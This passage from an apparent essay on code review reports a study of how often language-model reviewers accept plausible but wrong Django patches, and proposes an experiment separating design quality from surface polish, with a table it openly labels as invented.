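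If a programmer's job title can change how readable identical code seems, as the seniority result suggests, then studies that use expert ratings to compare the taste of AI and human code should hide who wrote it, as METR tried to do with its maintainers. Hiding the author does not remove the effect of polish, because reviewers can still see it in the code.

### AI reviewers and patches that look right

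Many teams now have a language model review each patch before a person does, or instead of one. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well this works on "plausible but wrong" patches. They used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, all of which passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, according to stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels. Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run their own tests.

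| | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% |

At every setting, the models accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches. The researchers estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 83 percent of patches are correct before review, and 91 percent of the patches Opus accepts at medium effort would be correct.

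Part of the practitioners' theory is that deeper review catches more, and the researchers varied something like depth by running Opus at low and high effort. At high effort, Opus caught 13 more wrong patches, missed only one it had caught at low effort, and raised no more false alarms. At low effort, it accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong. Every review without recorded reasoning ended in acceptance.

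Doubts about the labels weaken these results considerably. In a later check, a language model classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as cases where the issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks for, so accepting them may have been right. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort over low effort is no longer clear for any of the models. Opus also recalled many of Django's official fixes from its training. It accepted 71 percent of wrong patches in reviews that relied on recalled fixes, compared with 46 percent in other reviews, though harder patches might explain both the reliance on recall and the higher acceptance rate. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose agent software uses this kind of review.

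"Plausible" means that a patch passed the original tests. Shen and colleagues did not measure how polished the patches looked or compare them with plainer versions. They also told the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, and to treat remarks about style and complexity as feedback. Under those instructions, a reviewer should accept the worse `LOG_WARNING()` patch even if it flags the stray line. The experiment therefore shows that AI reviewers miss many possible bugs, but it doesn't test whether they can judge design or whether polish affects them.

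### An experiment that crosses design with polish

To test whether polished code misleads reviewers, researchers would need four versions of each patch: a good design and a bad one, each with a plain and a polished surface. All four should pass the same tests. FrontierCode's pairs of working patches could supply the designs.

The plain and polished versions of the code should differ only in names, comments, layout and the description of the change. A program can check this by removing the comments, replacing every name with a neutral label and confirming that both versions have the same structure. The researchers should also remove signs of the original authors' habits from these features. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) report that four judges preferred ChatGPT's review comments to those of human experts, but the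 AI comments also had more polished grammar. They suggest running the human text through a language model to equalise the polish, then checking that judges can no longer tell the sources apart. The same method would work for names and comments in code.

Each reviewer would see only one version of a given patch, with no author or AI label, and would need access to the rest of the project. The researchers would record the verdict, the time taken and whether the reviewer identified the design fault. They would then time other developers, or agents, making the same later change to each version. Polish may save real work, and without measuring how much, nobody can tell whether reviewers overvalue it.

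These invented results show how the comparison would work:

| | Reviewers approve | Time for the next change |
|---|---|---|
| Good design, plain | 60% | 70 minutes |
| Good design, polished | 75% | 60 minutes |
| Bad design, plain | 30% | 100 minutes |
| Bad design, polished | 60% | 90 minutes |

Polish saves 10 minutes and good design saves 30, yet each raises approval by an average of 22.5 points, so reviewers in this example give a minute saved by polish three times as much weight as a minute saved by design. Polish also halves the gap in approval between good and bad designs, from 30 points to 15. If polish saved 30 minutes, reviewers would be right to value it as much as design, but it would still make good and bad designs harder for them to tell apart.

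None of the studies above combines all of these parts. Ryan and colleagues come closest. They crossed formatting with organisation, but they used different programs in different conditions, told participants whether the source was reputable, and did not time later changes. Other controlled experiments on code review have mostly varied how the review was carried out. Examples listed in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) include changing the order of the files, showing reviewers earlier comments and giving them an automatically generated review.

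Assuming the approval rates in the table, the reviewing half of the study would need about 300 reviews of each version, or 1,200 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that polish narrows the gap between designs. That is a lot but feasible, since Butler and colleagues collected 1,788 reviews at one company. An AI reviewer could do the work cheaply, since Opus at high effort cost Shen and colleagues about 12 cents a review, but its biases might not match a person's.

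Timing the later changes would be harder, as the wide margins of error in *Echoes of AI* showed. Researchers could reduce the error by giving every developer a working environment and recording active time automatically. They could also have each developer change several small programs, so that differences in speed between developers largely cancel out.
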